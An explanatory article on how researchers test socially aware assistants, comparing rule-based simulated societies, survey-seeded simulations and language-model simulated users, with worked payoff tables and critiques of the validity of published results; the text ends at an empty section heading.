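# Testing socially aware AI assistants with simulated and real users

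## What is a socially aware assistant, and what would it take to validate one?

A socially aware assistant is software that acts for one person while taking account of the situation, its norms and the other people its actions affect. Examples range from a program that sets a phone's ringer to a language-model agent that answers messages and books meeting rooms. Developers cannot stage every situation such an assistant will meet, so they test it largely in simulation, with simple software agents or language models in place of people. These tests do not establish whether the results hold for real people, which is harder to determine.

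Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2017) illustrate *Arnor*, a method for engineering such assistants, with the example of a phone call. Alice is in a meeting with her coworkers Charlie and Dave when her friend Bob calls. A program on her phone must choose between ringing loud, vibrating and staying silent. A loud ring interrupts everyone and may earn Alice some nasty looks, and if she answers, Charlie and Dave overhear things about her and about Bob. For a casual call, it would be enough to stay silent and send Bob a note that she is busy. But if Bob has been in a car accident and wants help, silence could make him trust Alice less, whereas if the phone rings and her colleagues learn why, they would "presumably" not frown at her. The example depends on that assumption, which the researchers had not checked with any actual coworkers.

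### Users, norms and values

Alice is the primary user, the person for whom the assistant acts. Bob, Charlie and Dave are affected others, people who do not operate the assistant but are affected by what it does. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and describes assistants whose memory, permissions and goals often still belong to a single user. The standard chat format has one "user" role for all human input, so an assistant may mistake a bystander's words for the user's.

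An assistant can harm people other than its user without breaking any rule. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. The paper measures a person's influence as the mutual information between their actions and the later state of the world. This is high when different actions lead to different outcomes, and zero when the person's actions make no difference. A bystander counts as disempowered if their influence, added up over time, is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. In simulated grid worlds where the assistant served only one user, between 27 and 96 per cent of the layouts showed such a loss, depending on the conditions. These percentages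 are weak evidence about workplaces, because the simulated people never adapt to the assistant and a grid world is very different from an office. But the same mechanism could plausibly operate in workplaces, and a test that scores only the user's satisfaction would miss the losses to everyone else.

Context means the features of a situation that can change which action is right: here the place, the company, Alice's activity and the urgency of the call. A norm is a shared expectation about what one party owes another in a given context. Ajmeri and colleagues write it as a formula with four slots:

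N(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)

The subject owes something to the object, the antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what must then happen. The commitment to keep phones quiet in meetings is written C(phone user, coworker, place = meeting, ring = silent). Alice also has a commitment to callers to answer them, and the two conflict when Bob calls. A developer can settle the conflict by ranking norms for each context, with the meeting norm above the one about friends' calls, but that ranking looks wrong once Bob has his accident.

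A sanction is a reaction, such as a scowl or a word of thanks, that shows approval or disapproval when someone keeps or breaks a norm. Breaking a norm can also earn approval. In *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018) give the example of a physician who reveals a patient's private data to save the patient's life. They also point out that explaining a breach can refine the norm. If Alice answers a call during a meeting and her colleagues learn that it was from her sick father, the rule against taking calls in meetings gains an exception for urgent ones.

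Norms rest on values, the ideals that people think worth pursuing. In the 2019 dissertation *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, Ajmeri notes that answering an urgent call in a meeting may promote the caller's safety but reduce the privacy of everyone attending. People weigh such values differently. An attitude is a person's general leaning. For example, the privacy scholar Alan Westin sorted people into fundamentalists, who are reluctant to share personal information, pragmatists, who share it when they expect some benefit, and the unconcerned. A preference is narrower and ranks particular options in a particular context. Alice, for instance, would rather have her phone vibrate than ring for Bob's call in this meeting, but would want it to ring if he were hurt. The assistant needs this ranking, which a developer might not know even after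 learning Alice's exact attitude to privacy.

### Contextual integrity

The phone might also disclose information. To excuse the ring, it might tell Charlie and Dave about Bob's accident, which Bob may not want. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity gives a way to describe this problem. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, with the norms of the social setting determining what is appropriate. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, hold that a description of any flow must name five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as consent or notice. Changing any one of these makes a different flow, which must be judged separately. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies this point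 to AI companies that refer users' conversations to the authorities. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, illustrate the same point with a home address. After an online purchase, the address may properly go to the delivery team. It may not go to another shopper or to the retailer's marketing staff, even though the order requires an address.

In Alice's meeting, the phone is the sender, her coworkers are the recipients, Bob is the subject and his accident is the information. The terms are whatever Bob had in mind when he called for help, and he probably expected only Alice to hear. Saying only that the call is urgent would change the type of information, and might be appropriate even if mentioning the accident is not. Engelmann and Nissenbaum allow that some flows fall under no norm, so their appropriateness is indeterminate. A tester has no agreed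 answer to score the assistant against in those cases.

### What a test would have to establish

The developer might decide that the phone should stay silent in meetings unless the caller marks the call as urgent. Verification checks whether the program does what the developer specified, for example by giving it a meeting and an urgent call and seeing whether the phone rings. Validation checks whether the specification is what people need. The phone could follow the rule perfectly and still fail them, because callers mark everything as urgent, or because a vibration would have alerted Alice without her colleagues noticing. More verification will not reveal these problems, because it only compares the program with the rule.

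Validation requires a measure of how well the phone serves people, and that measure needs construct validity, meaning that it captures what it is named after. Suppose a tester counts scowls in the meeting room and calls the result "social awareness". The count really measures quietness, so a phone that never rings gets top marks, because the effect on Bob, at the roadside, isn't counted. Ebead and colleagues guard against this problem in their experiments on information sharing by scoring proper disclosure as well as proper refusal. A model that always withholds gets full marks in the scenarios where it should refuse, but fails every scenario where the rightful recipient asks.

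External validity is whether a result holds for people and situations outside the test. A ringer tuned on one team's relaxed weekly meetings may do badly in an examination hall, or among colleagues who are easily upset by interruptions. Engelmann and Nissenbaum find weak external validity in AI evaluation generally, citing an analysis of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers in which performance figures rarely covered anything beyond curated datasets. They also call accuracy rates "empty validators" when nothing connects the number to the concept it is supposed to measure.

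### Why nobody can test every context

The location-sharing survey in *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) combined eight places, among them a library, an airport, a hurricane and a drug rehabilitation centre, with five kinds of company: nobody, coworkers, family, friends or a crowd. That gives 8 × 5 = 40 cases. Suppose we use the same cases for the phone and add three yes-or-no features: whether the call is urgent, whether the caller has already rung once, and whether Alice is speaking at the time. Each feature doubles the count, which gives 40 × 2³ = 320 cases. With ten such features there would be 40,960. Observing all three ringer settings in each of the 320 cases takes 960 trials for one Alice, one Bob and one set of colleagues. Other people would react differently, so the tester would have to repeat the trials with many groups.

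Even if most of these cases are dull, testing a well-chosen sample may not be enough. Sampling works well when each feature has the same effect everywhere, because the tester can then study features one at a time, but the effects of the phone's features depend on context. Urgency can decide whether the phone should ring in a meeting and make no difference at home, where it would ring anyway, so a trial at home teaches the tester nothing about urgent calls in meetings. Some cases, such as a car accident or a hurricane, are also impractical to stage. And the list of features is open-ended. Ajmeri and colleagues concede in *Elessar* that imagining all possible contexts would be challenging even with a larger survey.

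The number of possible combinations also limits questionnaires. *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,738 people about information flows around voice assistants in the home. Even with that many respondents, it treated the speaker as the only subject of the information to keep the number of combinations down. The design therefore leaves out the people a speaker talks about, who are clear examples of affected others.

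### What simulation assumes and what trials miss

A computer can run through 320 cases almost instantly, but to score them it needs a number for how much each person minds each outcome. Ajmeri et al. set these numbers in advance for their 2018 simulation of the phone. The table gives their payoffs for a friend's call during a meeting, before the colleagues in the room hear any explanation. The last two columns total the payoffs with one colleague in the room and with two, each counted separately.

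| Call and response | Alice | Bob | Each colleague | Sum, one colleague | Sum, two colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, answered | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Casual, ignored | 0.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Urgent, answered | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Urgent, ignored | −0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

With one colleague present, the better choice is to ignore a casual call and answer an urgent one, as most people would expect. With both Charlie and Dave present, ignoring the emergency gets the higher total, a result few people would accept. It depends on a payoff table that gives one colleague's irritation the same weight as the injured caller's need, and on a choice about whether to count two colleagues once or twice. In the same simulation, an explanation can change a colleague's payoff from −1.00 to +1.00 if the colleague would also have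 answered such a call. This corrects the result, but the researchers also chose the +1.00. Simulations with these payoffs can show their consequences over thousands of calls, but they are not evidence that real colleagues feel that way.

A trial with people has the opposite strengths. When a real Alice is in a real meeting, researchers can observe her colleagues' reactions, including ones nobody had thought to put in a table. But the trial will cover only a few contexts, mostly ordinary ones, and the emergency that makes the phone's decision hard will probably not occur.

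Developers have looked for methods between the two. They can survey people and use the answers to set the preferences of a simulated society, as in *Elessar*, or instruct language models to play the people. Both methods still rest on assumptions about what people want. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that users may perceive an outcome differently in reality than when they complete a survey. In the 2018 paper, they had already noted that it is difficult to test an assistant with end-users across contexts and to reliably elicit their attitudes and preferences. These difficulties are connected, because a simulation can replace the missing trials only if it starts from preferences that somebody has elicited or made up.

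## How does a simulated society test an assistant?

A simulated society is a program in which many software agents interact by set rules. Each agent represents one person and that person's assistant. The developer defines the contexts that can occur and the norms in each, and gives every agent preferences, usually as a table of payoffs. The program moves the agents from place to place, where they act and sanction one another. At the end, the developer averages the payoffs and counts the sanctions. To compare two assistant designs, the developer runs the same society twice and changes only the assistants' decision rule.

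Social scientists call this technique agent-based simulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), no overall equation governs such a model, because each individual follows its own local rules. A well-known example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which squares of two colours on a chessboard represent households with preferences about the colours next to them. Even when the households had only a mild preference for their own colour, the board ended up fully segregated. The simulation showed a result that is hard to see from the rules, since none of them mentions segregation, but it could not show whether real households have such preferences.

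### A meeting room where things change

Ajmeri and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2017 to evaluate *Arnor*, the design method behind the example of Alice's phone. Thirty students on a graduate computer science course took part for six weeks. One group designed a ringer program with Arnor and the other with Xipho, an older method. The Arnor group needed 13.27 hours on average and the Xipho group 17.72, though the quality of their design models did not differ significantly. The researchers then put the finished programs into a simulated meeting room, where calls kept coming in, and tried four scenarios:

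- Norms fixed: everyone in the room remains committed to keeping phones silent.
- Norms change: the commitment expires partway through.
- Context changes: all but two of the participants leave.
- Sanctions change: the participants react badly to a loud ring at first, and later more neutrally.

Programs from both groups implemented 80 per cent of the requirements for adapting to such changes. Of these, the Arnor programs got 100 per cent right and the Xipho programs 95 per cent. This measure, adaptability correctness, is a form of verification because it compares the code with a list of requirements. The groups differed less on measures closer to what people in the room would notice. Norm compliance, the share of norms satisfied, was largely similar, though slightly higher for Arnor when the norms stayed fixed. The Arnor programs drew fewer sanctions in three scenarios, but when the sanctions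 changed, they adapted a little more slowly and drew slightly more.

It is unclear whether this test used any data from real users. The paper's introduction describes the testbed as "seeded with crowdsourced data", but its section on threats to validity leaves collecting such data to future studies. Ajmeri and colleagues concede there that the programs mostly reflect the privacy attitudes of the students who wrote them, and they call real data on users' attitudes, preferences and contexts "essential, though nontrivial" to collect. The testbed could probably take in such data, but the reported experiments probably ran without it. A student who dislikes interruptions may therefore have programmed a phone to stay quiet, and the results can't show whether real colleagues or callers would have wanted that.

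### Agents that explain why they broke a norm

In 2018, Ajmeri and colleagues built a larger society, of 250 or 1,000 agents, to test whether it helps for agents to explain why they break a norm. The agents move between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. By default, they should answer calls at home, at parties and in the emergency room, and ignore them in meetings and in the library. Under other norms, which depend on the caller, agents should answer every call except casual ones from strangers. The two sets of norms conflict when, for example, a friend calls during a meeting.

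The researchers compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents follow the list of norms and choose at random when two of them conflict. Sanctioning agents start the same way but record how others react, and after about 1,000 steps they choose the action with the best predicted payoff. Explaining agents, which the researchers call Poros agents, also learn from experience, but they tell their neighbours who called and how urgent the call was. The neighbours then work out what they would have done in that situation and sanction accordingly.

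Each run lasted 3,000 steps, and the table gives the results after they had settled. Social cohesion is the share of agents that regard an action as complying with the norms. Social experience combines the payoffs to everyone a call affects. The paper describes it as an average, but no single payoff exceeds 1.00, so any figure above 1.00 must be a total of some kind.

| How agents weigh payoffs | Kind of agent | Social experience | Social cohesion |
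|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally (1,000 agents) | Fixed | 0.56 | 52.7% |
| | Sanctioning | 1.21 | 63.5% |
| | Explaining | 2.19 | 83.2% |
| Neighbours above themselves (250 agents) | Sanctioning | −0.33 | 41.3% |
| | Explaining | −0.14 | 48.4% |
| Themselves far above others (250 agents) | Sanctioning | 1.22 | 63.5% |
| | Explaining | 2.13 | 82.0% |

Part of the large apparent gain from explaining comes from the scoring. The neighbours of explaining agents have a different payoff table, the only one that gives +1.00 instead of −1.00 to a colleague who would also have answered the call. So when Alice answers Bob's urgent call with one such colleague present, the same action earns a total of 3.00 if her phone is an explaining agent and 1.00 if it is a sanctioning agent. None of the reported experiments scores both kinds of agent with the same table, so the results don't show how much of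 the gap between 1.21 and 2.19 comes from better decisions. The study assumes, plausibly, that people forgive a breach when they agree with the reason for it, and works out the consequences.

More surprisingly, social experience fell below zero in the societies that put their neighbours first, once the agents had learned from their history. Ajmeri and colleagues attribute this to agents ignoring calls they should have answered. The result is similar to Schelling's because no rule specifies that too much consideration leaves people worse off overall, though the result still depends on the preset payoffs.

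The explaining agents always revealed the whole context, which could itself violate someone's privacy. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) addresses this problem with a simulation of 200 agents who decide whether to wear masks during a pandemic. An agent in its framework, *Exanna*, leaves a private fact out of its explanation unless the fact relates to a value that it or the observer holds. Bella, for example, can tell a health-minded colleague that she isn't wearing a mask because the office is safe, without mentioning her eczema. These agents withheld a quarter of their private information, and observers accepted 60 per cent of their explanations, compared with 58 per cent for agents that shared everything. The simulated society was very simple, however. Half of the agents cared only about health and half only about freedom, every agent could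 tell which type it was facing, and the payoffs were not based on a survey.

### Seeding a society from a survey

For *Elessar* (2020), Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81 per cent of them men, about sharing their location. The students first rated, on five-point scales, how comfortable they were with sharing personal information online and how far doing so had caused or could cause them bad experiences. The researchers used these ratings to group the students as cautious, conscientious or casual. The students then considered places such as an airport or a bar (visited with a fake ID), with different company, and chose whether to share their location with everyone, with friends, with their companions or with no one. In a second round they chose again, with a note on how each choice would affect the values of pleasure, privacy, recognition and security.

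Seeding means setting the starting preferences of simulated people from data about real ones. The society had 580 agents, ten for each student surveyed, and each agent took on its student's attitude and choices. The survey identified the option each student liked best, but the researchers set the numerical payoffs for all the options. For example, one student preferred to share with no one when at a conference with co-workers. Each of that student's agents got a privacy utility of 1 if the assistant shared with no one, and 0.5 if it shared with companions.

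The agents moved at random among eight places for 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran each setting three times. They compared Elessar with three simpler rules: follow the primary user's preferences alone, take the most restrictive policy that anyone present prefers, or take the most common one. They recorded the mean utility across the society, which they call social experience, and the best and worst utility that anyone received in an interaction. They also measured fairness, which they define as one divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period. The table shows the results for a society with the same mix of attitudes as the survey respondents.

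| Rule | Social experience | Best individual | Worst individual | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Most common | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar's mean result is about 2 per cent better than that of the most common policy. Its advantage is much larger for the worst-off person, whose loss is half what it is under the next best rule. The researchers then built three more societies, dominated by cautious, conscientious and casual users. Elessar came first in all three for the worst-off person and for fairness. It also came first on social experience in the cautious and conscientious societies, but in the casual society the most common policy scored 1.387 to Elessar's 1.383.

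### Frank and Harold in Times Square

Elessar decides with an adapted version of VIKOR, a method for choosing between options when several criteria conflict. Write f(v, a) for the utility of value v if the assistant takes action a, and w(v) for the weight of that value. Let f*(v) and f⁻(v) be the best and worst utilities that any available action gives for v. The method computes three numbers for each action:

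S(a) = the sum over all values of w(v) × [f*(v) − f(v, a)] / [f*(v) − f⁻(v)]

R(a) = the largest single term in that sum

Q(a) = k × [S(a) − S*] / [S⁻ − S*] + (1 − k) × [R(a) − R*] / [R⁻ − R*]

S measures an action's total shortfall from the ideal, and R measures its worst single shortfall. A value that is the same under every action counts as zero. S* and R* are the lowest scores among the actions, and S⁻ and R⁻ are the highest. The constant k sets the balance between S and R. The assistant picks the action with the lowest Q.

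Ajmeri and colleagues illustrate this with Frank, a student who meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is, and he enjoys the recognition he gets from posting his location. Harold values his privacy and has forbidden Frank to share his whereabouts publicly. The assistant can share Frank's location with everyone, with their common friends or with Grace alone. Frank's pleasure and recognition each have weight 2, Harold's privacy has weight 4, and k is 0.5. The table lists the weighted shortfalls and omits the four values that no action affects.

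| | Everyone | Common friends | Grace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's recognition (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's security (weight 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harold's privacy (weight 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| S (total) | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| R (largest) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

For Grace alone, Q is 0.5 × (5 − 4.5)/(6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × (2 − 2)/(4 − 2), or about 0.17. This is the lowest score, so the assistant tells only Grace.

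Now suppose that Harold's privacy has weight 2, the same as Frank's pleasure. The totals become 2.5, 4 and 5, and the largest shortfall is 2 for all three actions. The second half of the formula would then divide zero by zero. If we set that half to zero, as the method does for values that never vary, only the totals matter, and the assistant shares Harold's location with the world.

| Weight of Harold's privacy | Q, everyone | Q, common friends | Q, Grace only | Chosen |
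|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Everyone |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | Grace only |

If Harold's weight is above 2 and at most 3, sharing with everyone ties with sharing only with Grace, and the method allows the assistant to pick either. The weight must be above 3 for sharing only with Grace to win outright. The researchers chose 4 because Harold is "highly cautious" about privacy, but that description fits a 3 equally well. Even with a weight of 4, sharing with everyone wins if the balance, k, is above 0.75. Harold's explicit prohibition does not prevent this, because norms enter the formula only through the utilities.

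The example also raises a question about construct validity, namely whether the method follows John Rawls's maximin principle, as Ajmeri and colleagues say it does. That principle favours the arrangement where the worst-off person does best, but R compares single values, whoever holds them, rather than people. The simulation scores a person's experience as the weighted sum of that person's utilities. Sharing only with Grace, the chosen action, gives Harold 7.5 and Frank 0.5, whereas sharing with everyone gives Frank 5.0 and Harold 1.5. The chosen action therefore has the higher total but leaves its worst-off person with less. Elessar did raise the worst individual experience on average in the simulation, so this case may be unusual, but the formula doesn't guarantee the maximin result that the researchers claim for it.

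### When the score uses the same numbers as the decision

In *Elessar*, the assistant chooses a policy using the same preset utilities that the researchers use to score its choice. An error in the survey or the preset numbers therefore cannot lower the score, because it affects both the choice and the standard used to score it. Suppose a student ticked "share with friends" for the airport but would in fact be annoyed to find friends waiting at the gate. The assistant shares with friends and gets full marks despite the annoyance. Such errors are likely because people's answers to questions of this kind are often unstable.

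This does not make the result a tautology, because Elessar minimises Q rather than optimising mean utility or fairness directly, and it lost narrowly to the most common policy in the casual society. The experiment shows that if people's preferences match the table, this rule serves the worst-off better than the three alternatives. The simulation provides no evidence on whether they do match.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, a later study from the same line of research, gives a sense of how much the overlap can matter. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) trained groups of four agents to forage for berries on a grid, where an agent can eat a berry or throw it to another agent. Some groups also received a reward of 0.4 whenever an action improved the well-being of the worst-off member, and a penalty of the same size when an agent passed up the chance.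 Well-being is the number of days an agent could survive on its health and the berries in its bag. The researchers lowered other rewards for these groups to avoid an obvious result. The table compares the groups that had the extra reward and penalty with ordinary cooperative agents in one of the two scenarios. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

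| Outcome | Ordinary agents | Agents rewarded for helping the worst-off | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being in the group | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any member | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 |

The largest gain by far is in the quantity the agents were rewarded for. The differences in berries eaten are not statistically significant, and the difference in survival is significant but negligible. Since berries in the bag count towards well-being, throwing one to a poorer neighbour raises the score before anyone eats it. Inequality did fall substantially, even in berries eaten, so the agents did more than earn their bonus. Still, a developer who reported only the first row would make the results look much better than the other rows suggest. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge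 that their scenarios are simple and that they aimed to demonstrate a method rather than to be realistic.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by hiding the answer from the assistant. In *NormGym* (2026), an agent joins a community on a grid and has to infer an unknown norm by watching how the others behave and which acts they punish. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so the agent can't rely on general knowledge of good manners, and a high score is evidence that it can learn a norm from sanctions. But because the norms are arbitrary, the test can't show whether the agent's behaviour would suit people in an actual meeting.

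*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) recommends comparing a simulation's results with independent data and existing models, and consulting domain experts. Robert Sargent's 2013 framework for checking simulations, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adopts for societies of language models, has four checks: whether the assumptions are reasonable for the purpose, whether the data are adequate, whether the program implements the model correctly, and whether its output matches the real system closely enough. *Elessar*'s survey provides some evidence on the data. But the study has no observations of how real companions reacted when an assistant shared their location, which a developer would need to check the output against reality.

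Ajmeri and colleagues recognise much of this, and they name three threats to validity and describe how they addressed each. The first is that simulation may be a poor way to evaluate an assistant, so they based the society on data from users. This improves the starting preferences, but the agents' reactions are still invented. The second is that people may experience an outcome differently in reality than in a survey, so they used immersive scenarios. These may well have made the answers more thoughtful, but they did not compare the answers with behaviour. The third is that attitudes vary, their sample may be unrepresentative and no survey can cover every context, so they simulated societies with different mixes of attitudes. This does test whether the mix matters, but all the mixes draw on the same survey and the same eight places, so they can't include kinds of people the survey missed,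 and other contexts remain untested.

### How many people are in a society of 580?

The society's 580 agents contain the answers of only 58 people, so the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations behind a result, is 58. Suppose that 30 per cent of the students wanted to share their location with everyone at a graduation ceremony. If they were a random sample of some larger population, the margin of error on that figure would be about 12 percentage points either way, at a 95 per cent confidence level. Treating the agents as 580 separate people would shrink it to less than 4 points, even though nobody had answered any more questions. Because the respondents were all students at a university and four-fifths of them were men, even the wider margin understates the uncertainty for the general public.

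Running the program for longer has a similar effect on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two rules really performed equally well. In a simulation, the chance variation comes from the agents' random moves and meetings, and it averages out over many steps. If the steps are roughly independent, four times as many of them halve the random error and double the test statistic. With enough steps, any nonzero difference between two rules becomes significant. The p-values below 0.01 in *Elessar* are therefore good evidence that its lead of 1.305 over 1.276 would reappear if somebody ran the program again with the same students' answers, but they are no evidence that it would reappear with 58 other students.

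Effect sizes can mislead in the same way. Tzeng and colleagues ran each of their societies ten times for 30,000 steps, and they report p < 0.001 and a "large" effect for the difference between 60 and 58 per cent of explanations accepted. They measured effects with Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation of the comparison group. In an experiment with people, that standard deviation reflects how much people differ. In a simulation where each data point averages many interactions, it mostly reflects leftover randomness, which can be so tiny that a small difference produces a large effect size. The difference of two percentage points is therefore more useful to a developer. For privacy, the comparison agents shared everything and always scored zero, so their standard deviation was zero and the paper lists the effect as infinite. The effect sizes for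 accepted explanations, 1.80 and 3.11, are also identical to those for social experience, so one pair may be a copying error.

To test *Elessar* better, the developer would draw 58 students at random from the survey, allowing repeats, build a society from them, run all four rules and note which came first. Repeating this a thousand times would require only computing time and would show how often Elessar's lead depends on a handful of respondents. It would not make the students more representative, but it would give a realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

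### What the results can support

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three general purposes of simulation: prediction, understanding and exploration. It also quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's warning that the results of simulations "are not automatically reliable". The studies by Ajmeri and his co-workers give little support for predictions of real users' satisfaction, but they are more useful for understanding and exploration.

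Simulations can show whether a mechanism works at all. Before 2018, it was an open question whether agents that exchange reasons would settle on stable exceptions to a norm or fall into confusion. In the simulation, they settled on stable exceptions in both small and large societies. If the mechanism had failed even with cooperative agents and a payoff table designed to reward it, there would have been little reason to try it on people.

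Simulations can also compare rules under assumptions that everyone can inspect. Under the utilities assumed in *Elessar*, following the primary user alone leaves the worst-off person with a utility of −1.138, while a rule that weighs everybody's values leaves them with −0.568. The simulation tests both rules on the same population. A trial with real users would test them on different people on different days, so it could take a long time to measure the difference between them.

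Sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption and checking whether the conclusion still holds, is probably the most useful exercise. All these studies do some of it. The explaining agents of 2018 scored between 2.14 and 2.19 in four networks of different size and density, and Elessar's advantage for the worst-off person held through every change in the mix of attitudes. But the payoffs, the most doubtful assumption, stayed the same throughout.

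Varying them can change which action scores higher. With the 2018 payoffs and two colleagues in the room, ignoring Bob's emergency scored higher than answering it, but that result assumes a stake of 1.00 for each colleague. At a stake of 0.85, answering totals 0.30 and ignoring 0.20, so the phone should ring. The result flips at 0.875. A questionnaire is unlikely to measure irritation that finely, so a careful developer would conclude that the simulation does not settle this case. The same is true of Harold's case at any weight between 2 and 4. Where a result holds over the whole plausible range, the developer can act on it without knowing the exact number, and need only survey people about the remaining cases.

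Varying the parameters will not always locate the fault. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) points out that researchers can calibrate a model's parameters only if its structure is adequate, yet they can judge the structure only with some parameters in place. If Elessar broadcasts Harold's location when his privacy has a weight of 2, the weight may be too low, or perhaps no assistant should weigh one person's explicit prohibition against another's enjoyment, whatever the weights. Observations of real people could help decide between these explanations, but further runs of the same program could not.

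Newer societies replace the payoff table with a language model, which makes the agents' reactions richer and their assumptions harder to see. In *PAVE* (2026), agents judge when it is legitimate to break a rule such as stopping at a red light, and a language model rates the benefit of the violation from 1 to 100. The designers still decide how much urgency counts, but they do so in the prompt, which calls for higher ratings when urgency is strong and ratings of 5 to 20 in routine conditions. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed the growing field of such simulations and found that it still does too little to validate them. It argues that language models may make the problem worse, because they are black boxes whose behaviour is hard to interpret and replicate. When an agent's preferences are inside a language model, readers can't redo the sums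 by hand to find the weight at which the answer changes, as they can for Harold and Frank.

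## How do language models play the user in tests?

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person talking to the assistant under test. The developer gives it a persona, which describes the person to play, and a goal that the assistant cannot see. The two programs exchange messages until a stopping rule ends the conversation. A fixed check or another language model then scores the result.

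*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind for customer service. In one task, a language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The assistant can't see any of these details, so it must ask Mei what she wants. It has the shop's policy and tools for changing the order database. The conversation ends when the model playing Mei writes an agreed marker.

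A program then checks that the database matches the only correct outcome, in which the water bottle is returned, and that the assistant's messages contained two required sums of money. The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran trial conversations and rewrote any ambiguous instructions to make sure that only one outcome was correct. Yao and colleagues point out that a bad conversation can still pass, for example if the assistant returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

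The customer's wording varies from run to run, so repeating a task tests the assistant's reliability. If an assistant succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k runs all succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations. With 6 successes in 8 runs, the estimate is 0.75 for one run and 15/28, or about 0.54, for two. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of single runs on the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row was about 25 per cent.

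Many social tasks have no correct database to compare the result with. For example, no record shows whether Alice's colleagues found her phone annoying. Developers therefore often use a language model as the judge. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), the simulated user estimates after each turn how close it is to its goal, so that the conversation can stop early. A separate model scores every turn.

Simulated users also make mistakes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent simulator can silently change the task, which makes the assistant look better or worse than it is. In the experiments for *TurnFlow* (2026), free-form simulators could drift from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. TurnFlow's own simulator therefore chooses the user's next action in a separate step that developers can inspect, and uses the language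 model only for the wording. The simulated user in *MultiVerse* (2026) mostly just answers direct questions, and human reviewers found no breach of its instructions in 97 of 100 conversations. The paper cites an earlier finding of errors in 40 to 47 per cent of conversations with τ-bench's original simulator. Reviews like these can verify that a simulator follows its instructions, but they don't show whether real customers behave that way.

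### Open language and hidden preferences

In the rule-based societies, a call was either casual or urgent, and a colleague either approved or disapproved. A language model playing Bob can explain that he is at the roadside, ask Alice not to tell her coworkers, and take offence at a curt reply. Designers don't have to list these reactions in advance, so a test may reveal problems that a payoff table leaves out.

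The drawback is that the preferences behind these reactions are hidden, as they are in societies of language models. Any preference missing from the persona comes from the model's training and the wording of the prompt. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) avoids this for long-term preferences by leaving them out of the simulated user. When the assistant asks about one, the model playing the user writes a placeholder, and the program replaces it with a prepared answer. This makes the preferences visible, but somebody has to write them, as with the payoff table.

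Even when a persona states a preference, the model does not always act on it. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid one trait among hundreds of others and gave the model an errand that never mentioned it. A vegan persona, for example, had to choose dishes in a questionnaire, refuse a chatbot's suggestion of salmon, and order a meal on a website and in a desktop app. The best model acted in line with the trait in 84.7 per cent of tasks. When an errand came in all four forms, however, models kept to the trait in all four only 37.9 to 64.3 per cent of the time. Diet is also an easy trait to check, because a meal either contains meat or doesn't. A tester of socially aware assistants may need to know how much the user minds being interrupted, which the persona probably doesn't mention.

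### An assistant trained on 1,000 personas

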